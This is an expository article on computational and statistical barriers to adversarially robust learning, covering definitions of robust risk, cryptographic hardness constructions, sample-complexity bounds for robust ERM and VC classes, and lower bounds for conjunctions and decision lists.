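# Computational barriers to adversarially robust learning

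## Robust classification and the resources it may lack

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email. It is adversarially robust if the label stays correct when an attacker makes a small change to the input. The earliest work on such attacks concerned spam filters. The field grew quickly after Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could alter the label a neural network gives to a photograph. They coined the term "adversarial example" for an input altered in this way (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019, *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*). Researchers then proposed many defences, and attackers broke many of them. Theorists began to ask whether only the training methods of the day were at fault, or whether limits on data or computing time would prevent any method from producing a robust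 classifier.

In a toy example of robust classification, the inputs are strings of nine bits. In class 0, the first bit is 0 and at most two of the other eight are 1. In class 1, the first bit is 1 and at least six of the others are 1. A classifier that reads only the first bit is always correct on unaltered inputs. But if an attacker flips the first bit of 001000000, which belongs to class 0, this classifier outputs 1. A classifier that takes the majority of all nine bits still outputs 0, because the altered string has two ones and seven zeros. The majority classifier is correct on every input as long as the attacker flips at most two bits.

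Both classifiers are perfect by the ordinary standard, but only one remains accurate under the attack. The first bit in this example is a label-revealing coordinate, an extra coordinate that gives the label and can be erased by an attacker. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) uses one to make ordinary learning trivial in a task whose robust version is hard, and several later constructions reuse it. In those tasks the remaining coordinates also determine the label, but computing it from them is much harder than taking a majority.

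### The learning setting

Most of the hardness results share one setting. There are two distributions of inputs, $D_0$ and $D_1$, one for each label. A learner receives a sample, meaning a number of independent random inputs from each distribution, and must output a classifier $h$. Then a fresh input $x$ arrives from one of the two distributions, an attacker replaces it by some nearby $z$, and $h$ has to name the distribution that $x$ came from. The training sample itself is clean. (Attacks that corrupt the training data, known as poisoning, are a separate subject.)

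The perturbation budget $\rho$ is the largest change the attacker may make to one input. It is a number of flipped bits for bit strings and a distance in some norm for real vectors. The ball $B_\rho(x)$ is the set of all points within $\rho$ of $x$. A classifier $h$ is robust for the pair if, for each label $i$ and $x$ drawn from $D_i$, the probability that $B_\rho(x)$ contains a point $z$ with $h(z)\neq i$ is small, say at most 1%.

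A learning task is a family of such pairs, and the learner does not know in advance which pair it faces. If the family contained only one pair, there would be nothing to learn, because the programmer could build in the right classifier. Bubeck and colleagues call a family robustly learnable if one algorithm succeeds on every pair in it with probability at least 2/3 over the sample. The choice of 2/3 is arbitrary, because the learner can reduce the chance of failure to $\eta$ with only about $\log(1/\eta)$ times as many examples.

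### Two definitions of robust risk

Robust risk is the probability that a random input can be changed within the budget so that the classifier errs. The definition leaves open what counts as an error at the changed point, and the literature has settled on more than one answer. Let $c$ be the true labelling function and $D$ the distribution of inputs. Gourdeau and colleagues distinguish the constant-in-the-ball risk

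$$R^C_\rho(h,c)=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\exists z\in B_\rho(x): h(z)\neq c(x)\big]$$

from the exact-in-the-ball risk

$$R^E_\rho(h,c)=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\exists z\in B_\rho(x): h(z)\neq c(z)\big].$$

The formulas differ in one symbol. The constant-in-the-ball definition requires $h$ to give every point near $x$ the true label of $x$, while the exact-in-the-ball definition requires $h$ to give each nearby point its own true label, even if that differs from the label of $x$.

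The two definitions of risk differ as much as possible for parity functions. A parity function adds up the bits in certain positions and outputs whether the sum is odd or even, so flipping any one of those bits flips the label. If the learner has found the target exactly, so that $h=c$, and the adversary can change one bit, the exact-in-the-ball risk is 0, because $h$ and $c$ agree everywhere. The constant-in-the-ball risk is 1, because every input is one bit away from a point with the other label.

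The two risks can also disagree in the other direction. Let the true label be the first bit, let every input that $D$ produces start with 0, and let $h$ always output 0. Then $h$ outputs the original label however the input is changed, so the constant-in-the-ball risk is 0. But flipping the first bit gives a point whose true label is 1, which $h$ misclassifies, so the exact-in-the-ball risk is 1.

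Which definition is better depends on what the changed input means. A stop sign with a vandal's sticker on it is still a stop sign, so the original label is the one that matters. If the change can turn one kind of object into another, it makes no sense to require the original label. Anyone who has $h$ and a labelled example can in principle check the constant-in-the-ball condition, while checking the exact-in-the-ball condition requires the true labels of points outside the sample. Gourdeau and colleagues still prefer the exact-in-the-ball definition, because they think an attacker's power should come from making the classifier differ from the truth.

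The choice of definition often makes no difference. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, compared these definitions (under other names) with a third, which considers only whether a perturbation changes the classifier's answer. Constant-in-the-ball and exact-in-the-ball risk coincide whenever the true label is the same throughout the ball around each input. All three coincide if the classifier is also right on all unperturbed inputs. When a problem is given as two distributions without a labelling function, constant-in-the-ball risk is the natural definition, and the cryptographic constructions use it.

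### PAC learning and polynomial time

The standard theory of learning without an attacker is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner sees random examples labelled by an unknown function from a known class. It must output a hypothesis with error at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the examples. The number of examples and the running time may grow only polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the input size $n$.

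Replacing ordinary error with robust risk gives a robust version of PAC learning. Gourdeau and colleagues use the exact-in-the-ball risk in their definition and require a polynomial number of examples. They let the learner output any function, even one outside the class that contains the target. The two-distribution setting includes ordinary PAC learning as the special case where the budget is zero and the pairs of distributions are all those that some function in the class separates.

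An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input size $n$. For an input of 100 bits, $n^3$ is a million steps and $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for feasibility, and "efficient" here means polynomial time. An algorithm that takes $n^{50}$ steps also counts as efficient but is useless in practice. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) warn in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* that their own classification of tasks is coarse for this reason.

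### Cryptographic assumptions and tools

For almost all tasks of practical interest, nobody knows how to prove unconditionally that no efficient algorithm learns them robustly. The best-known obstacle is the question of whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. It was still open in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). Researchers therefore rely on cryptographic assumptions, which are conjectures that no efficient algorithm solves some particular problem on randomly chosen instances. A hardness proof is then a reduction that turns any efficient robust learner for the task into an efficient algorithm for the problem in the conjecture. If the conjecture is true, no such learner exists.

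The evidence for these conjectures is mostly a record of failed attacks. RSA, the first practical public-key encryption system, probably depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, which mathematicians have studied for about 350 years, as SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) notes. But in a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Neither company published details. SMBlog infers from the US National Security Agency's advice that some elliptic curves, a popular alternative to RSA, are weaker than experts had thought, and that factoring is still hard. A large enough quantum computer would make factoring easy in any case, so a hardness result based on factoring applies only to learners without one.

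Some lattice problems, another source of assumptions for robust learning, also face new attacks. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, describes a quantum algorithm that attacks certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. It runs in time $n^{O(\log n)}$, only slightly more than polynomial, when one other parameter stays fixed. At the key sizes now in use, the attack would still need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, so its importance lies in how security grows with key size. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, the kind behind the plain learning-with-errors problem. The statement also mentions classical attacks on structured lattices that build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that a basic logic problem takes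 exponential time. A hardness result is therefore safer if it relies only on a weak, general assumption.

The weakest assumption in common use is that *one-way functions* exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. The usual candidate is multiplication of two large primes. Multiplying 83 by 97 is quick, but factoring 8,051 takes longer, and the difference grows rapidly as the primes get larger.

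A *pseudorandom generator* stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random one. An observer with unlimited time can tell the difference by trying every seed.

A *pseudorandom function* has a secret key that lets its holder compute the function on any input. Without the key, someone with limited computing power can't tell it from a random function, even after seeing its values at many inputs of their choosing. Cryptographers can build both pseudorandom generators and pseudorandom functions from any one-way function.

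A *trapdoor* is secret information that makes an otherwise hard problem easy. Some pseudorandom generators have a trapdoor, such as the two prime factors of a public number, and only someone who knows it can distinguish their output from random.

An *error-correcting code* is a redundant encoding from which a decoder can recover the message after limited tampering. Writing every bit three times is a crude example, since a majority vote repairs one flip in each triple. Good codes allow efficient recovery even when an adversary damages nearly a quarter of the bits and chooses which ones.

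A *digital signature* is a short tag that the holder of a secret key attaches to a message. Anyone can check the tag with the matching public key. Without the secret key, producing a valid tag for a new message is infeasible.

### Five reasons a task may resist robust learning

In 2018 the best defence available was still far from robust. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, its accuracy fell below 50% under perturbations of around 0.01 per pixel value, while ordinary classifiers scored above 95% on clean images. Bubeck and colleagues proposed four mutually exclusive explanations for this state of affairs. Later that year Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, noticed a gap in the list: a robust classifier might exist, and might even be easy to specify, yet take too long to evaluate on any given input.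 With that case added, the possibilities are these:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. A robust classifier exists, but no efficient algorithm computes it.
3. An efficient robust classifier exists, but identifying it takes too many examples.
4. A modest number of examples identifies an efficient robust classifier, but no efficient algorithm can find it.
5. An efficient algorithm could find one, and nobody has discovered that algorithm yet.

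Degwekar and colleagues call these the five worlds of robust learning. Which world a task belongs to depends on the attacker's budget as well as the distributions. In the nine-bit example, the majority classifier withstands an attacker with a budget of two. With a budget of three, the attacker can turn some inputs from each class into the same string with five ones, so no classifier can label both correctly.

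The argument that robust classifiers may not exist comes from high-dimensional geometry. Diochnos and colleagues considered inputs drawn uniformly from all $n$-bit strings and any classifier that errs on 1% of them. They proved that changing about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ bits is enough to raise the exact-in-the-ball risk to 50%, and about $2.34\sqrt{n}$ bits to raise it to 99%. For 10,000-bit strings, that is about 117 and 234 bits.

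The constant comes from the Hamming ball, which is the hardest to reach of all sets that contain 1% of the strings. One example is the set of strings with the fewest ones. The number of ones in a random string has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/2$, and the lowest 1% begins about 2.33 standard deviations below the middle, so a typical string is about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ flips away from the error region. Improving the classifier's accuracy helps little unless it eliminates all errors. By the same calculation, an error rate of one in a million raises the distance only to about $2.4\sqrt{n}$.

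It is doubtful how much of this applies to photographs, which are nothing like uniform random strings. Fawzi and colleagues proved a related bound for inputs that a smooth function generates from Gaussian noise. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn reply that people seem to classify images robustly with few errors, so a robust classifier for images presumably exists. If the Gaussian model fits images at all, the generating function probably stretches distances so much that the bound guarantees only that large, visible perturbations can change the classification.

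Bubeck and colleagues needed only a pseudorandom generator that stretches $n/2$ bits to $n$ to construct a task for which a robust classifier exists but takes too long to compute. One class consists of uniformly random strings and the other of the generator's outputs. At most $2^{n/2}$ of the $2^n$ strings are outputs, so a random string almost certainly lies far from all of them. A classifier with unlimited time can compare its input with every output and tolerate changes to a constant fraction of the bits. An efficient classifier does barely better than random guessing even without an attacker, so the difficulty is not specific to robustness. Adding a coordinate that reveals the label makes the task trivial unless an attacker erases that coordinate.

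The case for a shortage of examples rests on work by Schmidt and colleagues, who studied two spherical Gaussian distributions in $d$ dimensions with centres about $\sqrt{d}$ apart. One example is enough to learn an ordinary classifier, but learning one that withstands a constant-sized change to every coordinate requires at least on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ examples. This gap is moderate, and Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proved that, under fairly mild conditions on the distributions, it cannot be much larger if computing time is unlimited.

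Even with enough examples to learn a robust classifier, finding one may take an infeasible amount of computation. The same three researchers constructed a task where this is true for statistical query algorithms, which see only approximate averages over the data. In a follow-up with Lee, they constructed another where it is true for all efficient algorithms, under a cryptographic assumption.

An undiscovered algorithm is the hardest possibility to rule out, because repeated failures are as consistent with it as with a real barrier. Gilmer and colleagues, for example, trained neural networks to tell points on one high-dimensional sphere from points on a larger sphere with the same centre, and found adversarial examples near most points. Yet the task has no such barrier, since a robust classifier can simply measure a point's distance from the centre and compare it with a threshold.

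### The attacker's computing power

All five possibilities concern what the defender lacks. Neither definition of robust risk takes the attacker's computing power into account. Both count an input as lost if a successful perturbation exists anywhere in the ball, even if, as Diochnos and colleagues point out, finding it would be infeasible. In effect, they assume an unbounded attacker, limited only by the perturbation budget. A bounded attacker also has limited computing power. A classifier has computational robustness if its risk is low against every bounded attacker, even if successful perturbations exist. Digital signatures are one way to achieve this.

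A result about robust learning can use each kind of attacker where it makes the claim stronger. Degwekar and colleagues require a robust classifier to withstand every perturbation within the budget when they claim that one exists. To claim that robust learning is infeasible, they require an efficient attacker, reasoning that perturbations nobody can find do no harm. They also require the attacker to be universal, meaning that a single procedure reduces every efficiently learned classifier to near-chance accuracy. Erasing the label-revealing coordinate takes one step and meets both conditions.

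Attackers also differ in what they know. Some have the classifier's full description, while others can only submit inputs and see the labels. Seeing only the labels is sometimes enough to learn the full description. For example, a classifier might output 1 exactly when certain secret positions of an $n$-bit input all contain a 1. An attacker can find every secret position by submitting the $n$ strings that contain a single 0, because the classifier outputs 0 exactly when that 0 is in a secret position.

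## Why few examples are enough when computing time is free

Suppose a learner has a list of candidate classifiers, at least one of which is robust for the task. The learner can compute each candidate's robust error on the sample and output the candidate with the lowest, a procedure called *robust empirical risk minimisation*, or robust ERM. Bubeck and colleagues proved that the number of examples robust ERM needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

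### The theorem for a finite list

Take a family of tasks in which every pair $(D_0,D_1)$ has a classifier with robust risk at most $\delta$ on each label. Choose one such classifier for each pair, and let $N$ be the number of different classifiers chosen. The learner receives $n$ examples from each class. For a candidate $f$, let $p_f$ be its true robust risk on whichever label is worse, and let $\hat p_f$ be the same quantity measured on the sample. The learner outputs the candidate with the smallest $\hat p_f$. The theorem states that, with probability at least 2/3, the output has robust risk at most $\delta+\delta'$, provided that $n$ is at least of order

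$$\frac{\delta+\delta'}{\delta'^2}\,\log N .$$

The proof first shows that the sample gives a good estimate for all candidates at once. For a single candidate, $\hat p_f$ is an average of $n$ independent yes-or-no outcomes, and by the Chernoff bound the probability of a large error in such an average falls exponentially with $n$. Summing over all candidates multiplies the probability of failure by at most $N$, and an increase in $n$ proportional to $\log N$ makes up for that. So with probability at least 2/3, every candidate satisfies

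$$|p_f-\hat p_f|\le\sqrt{\frac{p_f\log N}{n}}$$

up to a constant factor, which the rest of the argument ignores. With $n=4\frac{\delta+\delta'}{\delta'^2}\log N$, the right-hand side becomes $\frac{\delta'}{2}\sqrt{p_f/(\delta+\delta')}$.

The candidate that is robust for the actual task has true risk at most $\delta$. Its estimate is off by less than $\delta'/2$, so its measured risk is below $\delta+\delta'/2$.

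A candidate whose true risk $s$ exceeds $\delta+\delta'$ has a measured risk of at least $s-\frac{\delta'}{2}\sqrt{s/(\delta+\delta')}$. This lower bound equals $\delta+\delta'/2$ at $s=\delta+\delta'$ and increases from there. The learner therefore never outputs such a candidate, because the robust one has a lower measured risk.

For $\delta=\delta'=0.01$ and a list of $2^{1000}$ candidates, the formula with its leading constant of 4 gives about 550,000 examples per class (the ignored constant would change this somewhat). Doubling the list adds only about 555 more. But the procedure must compare all $2^{1000}$ classifiers, or about $10^{301}$. Even scoring one candidate can be slow, because the learner must check whether it errs anywhere in the ball around each example. If the inputs are 1,000-bit strings and the attacker may flip 10 bits, each ball contains more than $10^{23}$ points.

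### Infinite families and covering numbers

Many natural families contain infinitely many tasks, so $\log N$ is infinite. The usual remedy is to replace the family with a finite set of representatives such that every task is close to one of them. The *covering number* is the size of the smallest such set, and its logarithm replaces $\log N$.

Two distributions count as close if changing one into the other leaves a robust classifier robust. Bubeck and colleagues allow two kinds of change. The first moves a small fraction $\delta'$ of the probability anywhere, which raises the robust risk by at most $\delta'$. The second moves all of the probability by a small distance $\rho'$. A classifier that withstood a budget of $\rho$ before the move still withstands $\rho-\rho'$ after it, because the move and the attack together stay within $\rho$. The second kind matters for continuous data. For example,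 a distribution concentrated at 0 and one concentrated at 0.001 have no probability in common, but a classifier with a reasonable margin gives both points the same label.

Allowing both kinds of change gives a bound for data that resemble the output of a generative model, here a neural network that turns random Gaussian noise into data such as images. The network has $m$ weights between $-B$ and $B$, $\ell$ layers, at most $d$ units per layer, and Lipschitz activation functions, whose output changes by at most a constant times the change in their input. A small change in the weights then changes the outputs only a little, although the effect can grow by a factor of up to $dB$ with each layer. Rounding every weight to a fine enough grid therefore gives the finite set of representatives. The grid spacing must shrink exponentially with the number of layers, but taking the logarithm turns this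 into a factor of $\ell$, so the log of the covering number is of order $m\ell\log(dB/\delta')$. If each class of images lies close to the output of such a network, and a robust classifier exists, the number of examples required is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of layers.

The theorem rules out an exponential need for data, but it is only a rough guide to whether a particular dataset is large enough. For a network with a million weights, the bound is far above the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, so CIFAR-10 may still be too small for robust learning.

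### A task where robustness costs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) suggested in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning. They trained a network on attacked versions of CIFAR-10's training images. Under attack, the network classified all the training images correctly but only 47% of the test images, compared with about 87% of the test images without an attack.

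The theoretical model is the two-Gaussian task from the previous section. Each example has a random label $y=\pm1$ and an input $x=y\theta+\text{noise}$, where $\theta$ is an unknown vector of length $\sqrt d$ and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation equal to a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. The attacker can change every coordinate by up to $\rho$.

Without an attacker, the learner takes its single example $(x_1,y_1)$, sets $w=y_1x_1$ and labels a new input $x$ by the sign of the inner product $\langle w,x\rangle$. The copies of $\theta$ in $w$ and $x$ contribute $d$ to this score, while the noise vectors contribute only a small fraction of $d$, so the sign is correct at least 99% of the time.

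An attacker can reduce the score by $\rho$ times the sum of the absolute values of $w$'s coordinates. These coordinates are mostly noise of size about $d^{1/4}$, so the sum is about $d^{5/4}$, and the attack succeeds once $\rho$ is larger than about $d^{-1/4}$. Averaging $n$ examples divides the noise in $w$ by $\sqrt n$, so the attacker can then reduce the score through the noise by only about $\rho d^{5/4}/\sqrt n$, which is less than $d$ if $n$ is larger than about $\rho^2\sqrt d$. For a fixed small $\rho$, a hundredfold increase in dimension means ten times as many examples.

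No algorithm does much better, even with unlimited computing power. Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about $\rho^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, every learner has a robust error close to 1/2. In the proof, $\theta$ is random. Given the sample, the next positive example follows a Gaussian distribution centred at some vector $\bar z$, and the next negative example follows the same distribution centred at $-\bar z$. If the sample is small, every coordinate of $\bar z$ is smaller than $\rho$, so the attacker can subtract $\bar z$ from positive examples and add it to negative ones, which makes the two classes identical.

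The finite-list theorem limits how large such a gap can be. Bubeck and colleagues point out that the hard version of this task has essentially $2^d$ possible distributions, so robust ERM needs at most on the order of $d$ examples. The number of examples could grow exponentially with $d$ only if a family had doubly exponentially many essentially different tasks.

The gap can also vanish, as it does in a second task Schmidt and colleagues studied, where every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ before the attack. If $\rho<1$, rounding each coordinate to $\pm1$ undoes the attack, and one example is enough again. They think this explains much of the success of defences on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white. Adding a rounding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of MNIST examples it needed, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

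### Guarantees for every distribution

The results so far concern particular families of distributions. PAC learning instead fixes a class of classifiers and requires the learner to succeed on every distribution that some classifier in the class labels correctly. The relevant measure of the class's size is its VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension. A class *shatters* a set of $k$ points if its classifiers produce all $2^k$ possible labellings of them. The *VC dimension* $v$ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For thresholds on a line, which output 1 above some value and 0 below it, $v=1$, because no threshold labels the lower of two points 1 and the higher one 0. Linear classifiers through the origin in $d$ dimensions have $v=d$, and a class of $N$ classifiers has $v\le\log_2N$.

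Without an attacker, a class is PAC learnable exactly when $v$ is finite. About $v/\varepsilon$ examples are enough to reach error $\varepsilon$, and choosing any classifier in the class that fits the sample is nearly as good as the best method.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, asked whether the same holds for constant-in-the-ball risk, since under exact-in-the-ball risk distribution-free learning fails even for very simple classes. They let the attacker choose from any specified set of points around each input, usually a ball. They showed that finite VC dimension is still enough, but that robust ERM can fail, as can every other method of *proper learning*, which requires the output to belong to the class.

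The counterexample of Montasser and colleagues has $v=1$. Take $3m$ points whose balls do not overlap. For every choice of $m$ of these points, the class has one classifier, which outputs $+1$ everywhere except at one isolated flaw in the ball of each chosen point. No two classifiers share a flaw. The class can't shatter two points, because a classifier that labels both $-1$ must have both as flaws, and then every other classifier labels both $+1$. Now let the data be uniform on $2m$ of the points, all labelled $+1$, so that exactly one classifier in the class is robust. After $m$ examples the learner has seen at most half of these $2m$ points. If it chooses a classifier with no flaws near the points it has seen, all $m$ flaws lie near unseen points, and at least half of the unseen points are among the $2m$. On average, the robust risk of its choice is at least 1/4. By joining such constructions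 for all values of $m$, Montasser and colleagues obtained a single class that no proper learner can learn robustly from any number of examples.

An improper learner can take a majority vote of three classifiers from the class. Their flaws are all in different places, so the vote is $+1$ everywhere and has no robust error. The general learner of Montasser and colleagues also outputs a majority vote, but their bound on the number of examples was exponential in $v$ in the worst case.

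In August 2026, Montasser's *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* reduced this to order $v/\varepsilon$, the same as for ordinary learning, when some classifier in the class has zero robust risk. The algorithm runs robust ERM on many random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. A month later, Hanneke and Shaeiri's *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* independently proved the same bound, along with a rate of order $v/\varepsilon^2$ when no classifier in the class has zero robust risk. Both rates are the best possible up to constants, since ordinary learning is the special case with a budget of zero.

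Hanneke and Shaeiri's short proof for the first case runs robust ERM on each of the $2^m$ subsets of a sample of $m$ examples and takes the majority vote. To estimate the robust risk, it leaves out one example at a time and tests the vote of the remaining $m-1$ on it. Suppose the vote fails on $q$ of the $m$ left-out examples, and for each of these fix one point in its ball where the vote is wrong.

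- At each fixed point, at least half of the subsets that omit the example produce a wrong classifier. That is at least a quarter of all subsets. By averaging, at least 1/16 of all subsets produce classifiers that are wrong at $q/5$ or more of the fixed points.
- A class of VC dimension $v$ can produce at most $(eq/v)^v$ different patterns of errors on $q$ points, if $q\ge v$. So some single pattern with at least $q/5$ errors comes from at least $2^m/\big(16(eq/v)^v\big)$ subsets.
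- A subset that contains an example produces a classifier that is correct throughout that example's ball. All subsets with this pattern must therefore omit the same $q/5$ or more examples, and at most $2^{m-q/5}$ subsets do.

Comparing the two counts gives $2^{q/5}\le16(eq/v)^v$, which is false when $q>60v$. So the vote fails on at most $60v$ of the $m$ left-out examples, and its expected robust risk on a fresh example is of order $v/m$.

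This is consistent with the $\sqrt d$ gap in the Gaussian task. Linear classifiers need about $d$ examples on their worst distribution, with or without an attacker. The Gaussian task needs fewer in both cases.

### What the learners cost to run

The computing time of the voting methods depends on the number of calls to robust ERM and on how long each call takes. The number of calls depends on the dual VC dimension $v^*$, which is the VC dimension after points and classifiers exchange roles. It equals $v$ for linear classifiers, but for some classes it is as large as $2^{v+1}-1$.

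The 2019 learner makes on the order of $n^v$ calls for $n$ examples, plus up to about $n^{vv^*}$ further steps. With 1,000 examples, $v=3$ and the largest possible $v^*$ of 15, that is a billion calls and up to $10^{135}$ steps. Montasser's new algorithm makes only about $v^*$ calls, which can run in parallel. The exact form of the vote that Hanneke and Shaeiri analyse makes $2^m$ calls, but they show that randomly chosen subsets also work, with on the order of $v^*+\log m$ calls for each of several initial segments of the sample.

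For some classes this dependence on $v^*$ is unavoidable. Montasser constructed classes with $v^*=2^{v+1}-1$ for which any learner that makes fewer than $v^*$ calls can have a robust risk above 1/5, however many examples it has. By comparison, ordinary learning needs only three calls to ordinary ERM.

*Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) proposes a different learner that is close to optimal for every combination of class and attacker. With $2n-1$ examples, its worst-case expected robust risk is at most four times the lowest that any learner can guarantee with $n$. But it works on a graph with a vertex for every possible dataset of size $n$ that the class can label robustly, and this graph is usually infinite for continuous inputs. Even unlimited computing time may not be enough. *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner, 2024)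 shows that there are classes that a computer program can learn in the ordinary sense and some mathematical rule can learn robustly, but no program can learn robustly.

For classes with moderate $v$ and $v^*$, the remaining barrier is robust ERM. If an efficient algorithm for it exists, Montasser's voting method turns it into an efficient robust learner, at least when some classifier in the class has zero robust risk. So if no efficient robust learner exists for such a class, robust ERM must be infeasible, because either searching the class or checking the balls takes too long.

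## Conjunctions and decision lists under attack

The guarantees of the previous section concern constant-in-the-ball risk. Under exact-in-the-ball risk, where each nearby point keeps its own true label, a learner can need too many examples even for some of the simplest functions. In 2019, Gourdeau and colleagues began to work out when this happens. In their papers, "efficient" robust learning means learning from polynomially many examples, so the number of examples comes first here and computing time later. In this section, robust risk means exact-in-the-ball risk unless stated otherwise.

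### The functions and the distributions

A *monotone conjunction* outputs 1 exactly when every bit in some fixed set is 1. For example, $x_1\wedge x_3\wedge x_4$ outputs 1 on 10110 and 0 on 10010. A general conjunction may also require some bits to be 0.

A *k-decision list* is a chain of if-then rules. Each condition tests at most $k$ bits, and the first rule that applies determines the output. A 2-decision list might output 1 if $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, otherwise output 0 if $x_3=1$, and otherwise output 1. This list labels 101 as 1 and 111 as 0. Every conjunction is a 1-decision list that checks the required bits one by one and outputs 0 as soon as one has the wrong value.

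A distribution on bit strings is *$\alpha$-log-Lipschitz* if flipping one bit changes the probability of a string by at most a factor of $\alpha$. The uniform distribution has $\alpha=1$. If the bits are independent and each is 1 with a probability between 1/4 and 3/4, then $\alpha=3$ is enough. The condition allows some correlation between bits, but no bit can be an exact copy of another, because flipping one of the two would reduce the string's probability to zero.

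Conjunctions also illustrate why someone might avoid constant-in-the-ball risk. Take $x_1\wedge x_2\wedge x_3$ under the uniform distribution, with one flip allowed. Half of all inputs have at most one zero among the three bits, and a single flip can change the label of each of these. So the true function has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1/2, while a classifier that always outputs 0 has a risk of only 1/8. Gourdeau (2023) proves in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* that the constant 0 has a lower risk than the true function for every non-constant monotone conjunction.

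### One flip is enough if the distribution can be anything

Let $c_1(x)=x_1$ and $c_2(x)=x_2$. Suppose the first two bits always agree in the data and the other bits are independent coin flips. Then $c_1$ and $c_2$ give every example the same label, so no sample reveals which is the target.

Now let the attacker flip the first bit of an input. At the resulting point $z$ the two functions disagree, so whatever label a hypothesis $h$ gives to $z$ is wrong for one of them. This holds for every input, and therefore

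$$R^E_1(h,c_1)+R^E_1(h,c_2)\ \ge\ R^E_1(c_1,c_2)=1 .$$

Every hypothesis has a robust risk of at least 1/2 against one of the two targets, regardless of the number of examples or the computing time. Ordinary learning is easy here because both functions are correct on every unaltered input.

Gourdeau and colleagues extended the argument to every nontrivial class of functions. A class is trivial if it contains at most one function, or two functions that differ on every input, such as the constants 0 and 1. Any other class has two functions that agree at some input and disagree at another. If we change the first input into the second one bit at a time, we must reach a point $z$ where the functions agree that is next to a point where they disagree. If the data consist only of copies of $z$, the learner cannot tell the two functions apart, as before.

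A distribution concentrated on one point is a rather trivial counterexample. The published proof uses a less extreme distribution, which gives every string positive probability but makes strings that differ from $z$ in any relevant bit so rare that a polynomial number of examples will probably include none of them.

### Why the finite-list theorem does not help

Only $n$ functions copy a single bit of an $n$-bit input, so the theorem of Bubeck and colleagues on finite lists might seem to imply that about $\log n$ examples are enough to learn them robustly.

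But that theorem assumes that every task in the family has a robust classifier, and its sample bound is for constant-in-the-ball risk. In the example with two matching bits, no classifier is robust in that sense, because flipping one bit can turn either a string that starts with 00 (class 0) or one that starts with 11 (class 1) into a string that starts with 01.

Under exact-in-the-ball risk a robust classifier always exists, because the target itself has zero risk. The counting argument behind the theorem survives too. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, show that if a learner chooses from a finite set $\mathcal H$ that contains the target, and its choice makes no error anywhere in the balls around

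$$m=\frac1\varepsilon\Big(\ln|\mathcal H|+\ln\frac1\delta\Big)$$

random examples, then its robust risk is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The learner can't check for such errors because the sample doesn't include the true labels of the other points in each ball. Under constant-in-the-ball risk, the learner needs only the label at the centre, and Gourdeau points out that the distribution-free learners of Montasser and colleagues depend on this.

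How much the impossibility result matters is debatable. If one feature always duplicates another, an input in which they differ may not represent anything real, and Gourdeau suggests that it could be unfair to demand the right label for it. This is a good reason to study log-Lipschitz distributions, under which every string can occur and has about the same probability as its neighbours.

### The number of examples grows exponentially with the budget

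Robust learning can require many examples even under the uniform distribution. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) proved in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* that for any constant $\kappa<2$ and any large enough budget $\rho\le n/4$, $2^{\kappa\rho}$ uniform examples are too few to learn monotone conjunctions robustly.

The proof takes two conjunctions $c_1$ and $c_2$ on separate sets of $2\rho$ variables. A random input satisfies each of them with probability $2^{-2\rho}$, so the probability that both give the label 0 to all $m$ examples is

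$$\big(1-2^{-2\rho}\big)^{2m}.$$

This is at least 1/2 when $m$ is below about $0.35\cdot2^{2\rho}$. For $\kappa=1.7$, $2^{\kappa\rho}$ falls below that limit once the budget reaches six flips.

When every label in the sample is 0, the learner has no evidence about which of the two conjunctions is the target. With probability slightly above 1/2, a random input has at least $\rho$ ones among the $2\rho$ variables of $c_2$, so the attacker can change the remaining zeros among them to ones with at most $\rho$ flips. Then $c_2$ outputs 1, while $c_1$ almost certainly still outputs 0. So $R^E_\rho(c_1,c_2)$ is at least about 1/2, and by the same inequality as before, every hypothesis has a robust risk of at least about 1/4 against one of the two conjunctions.

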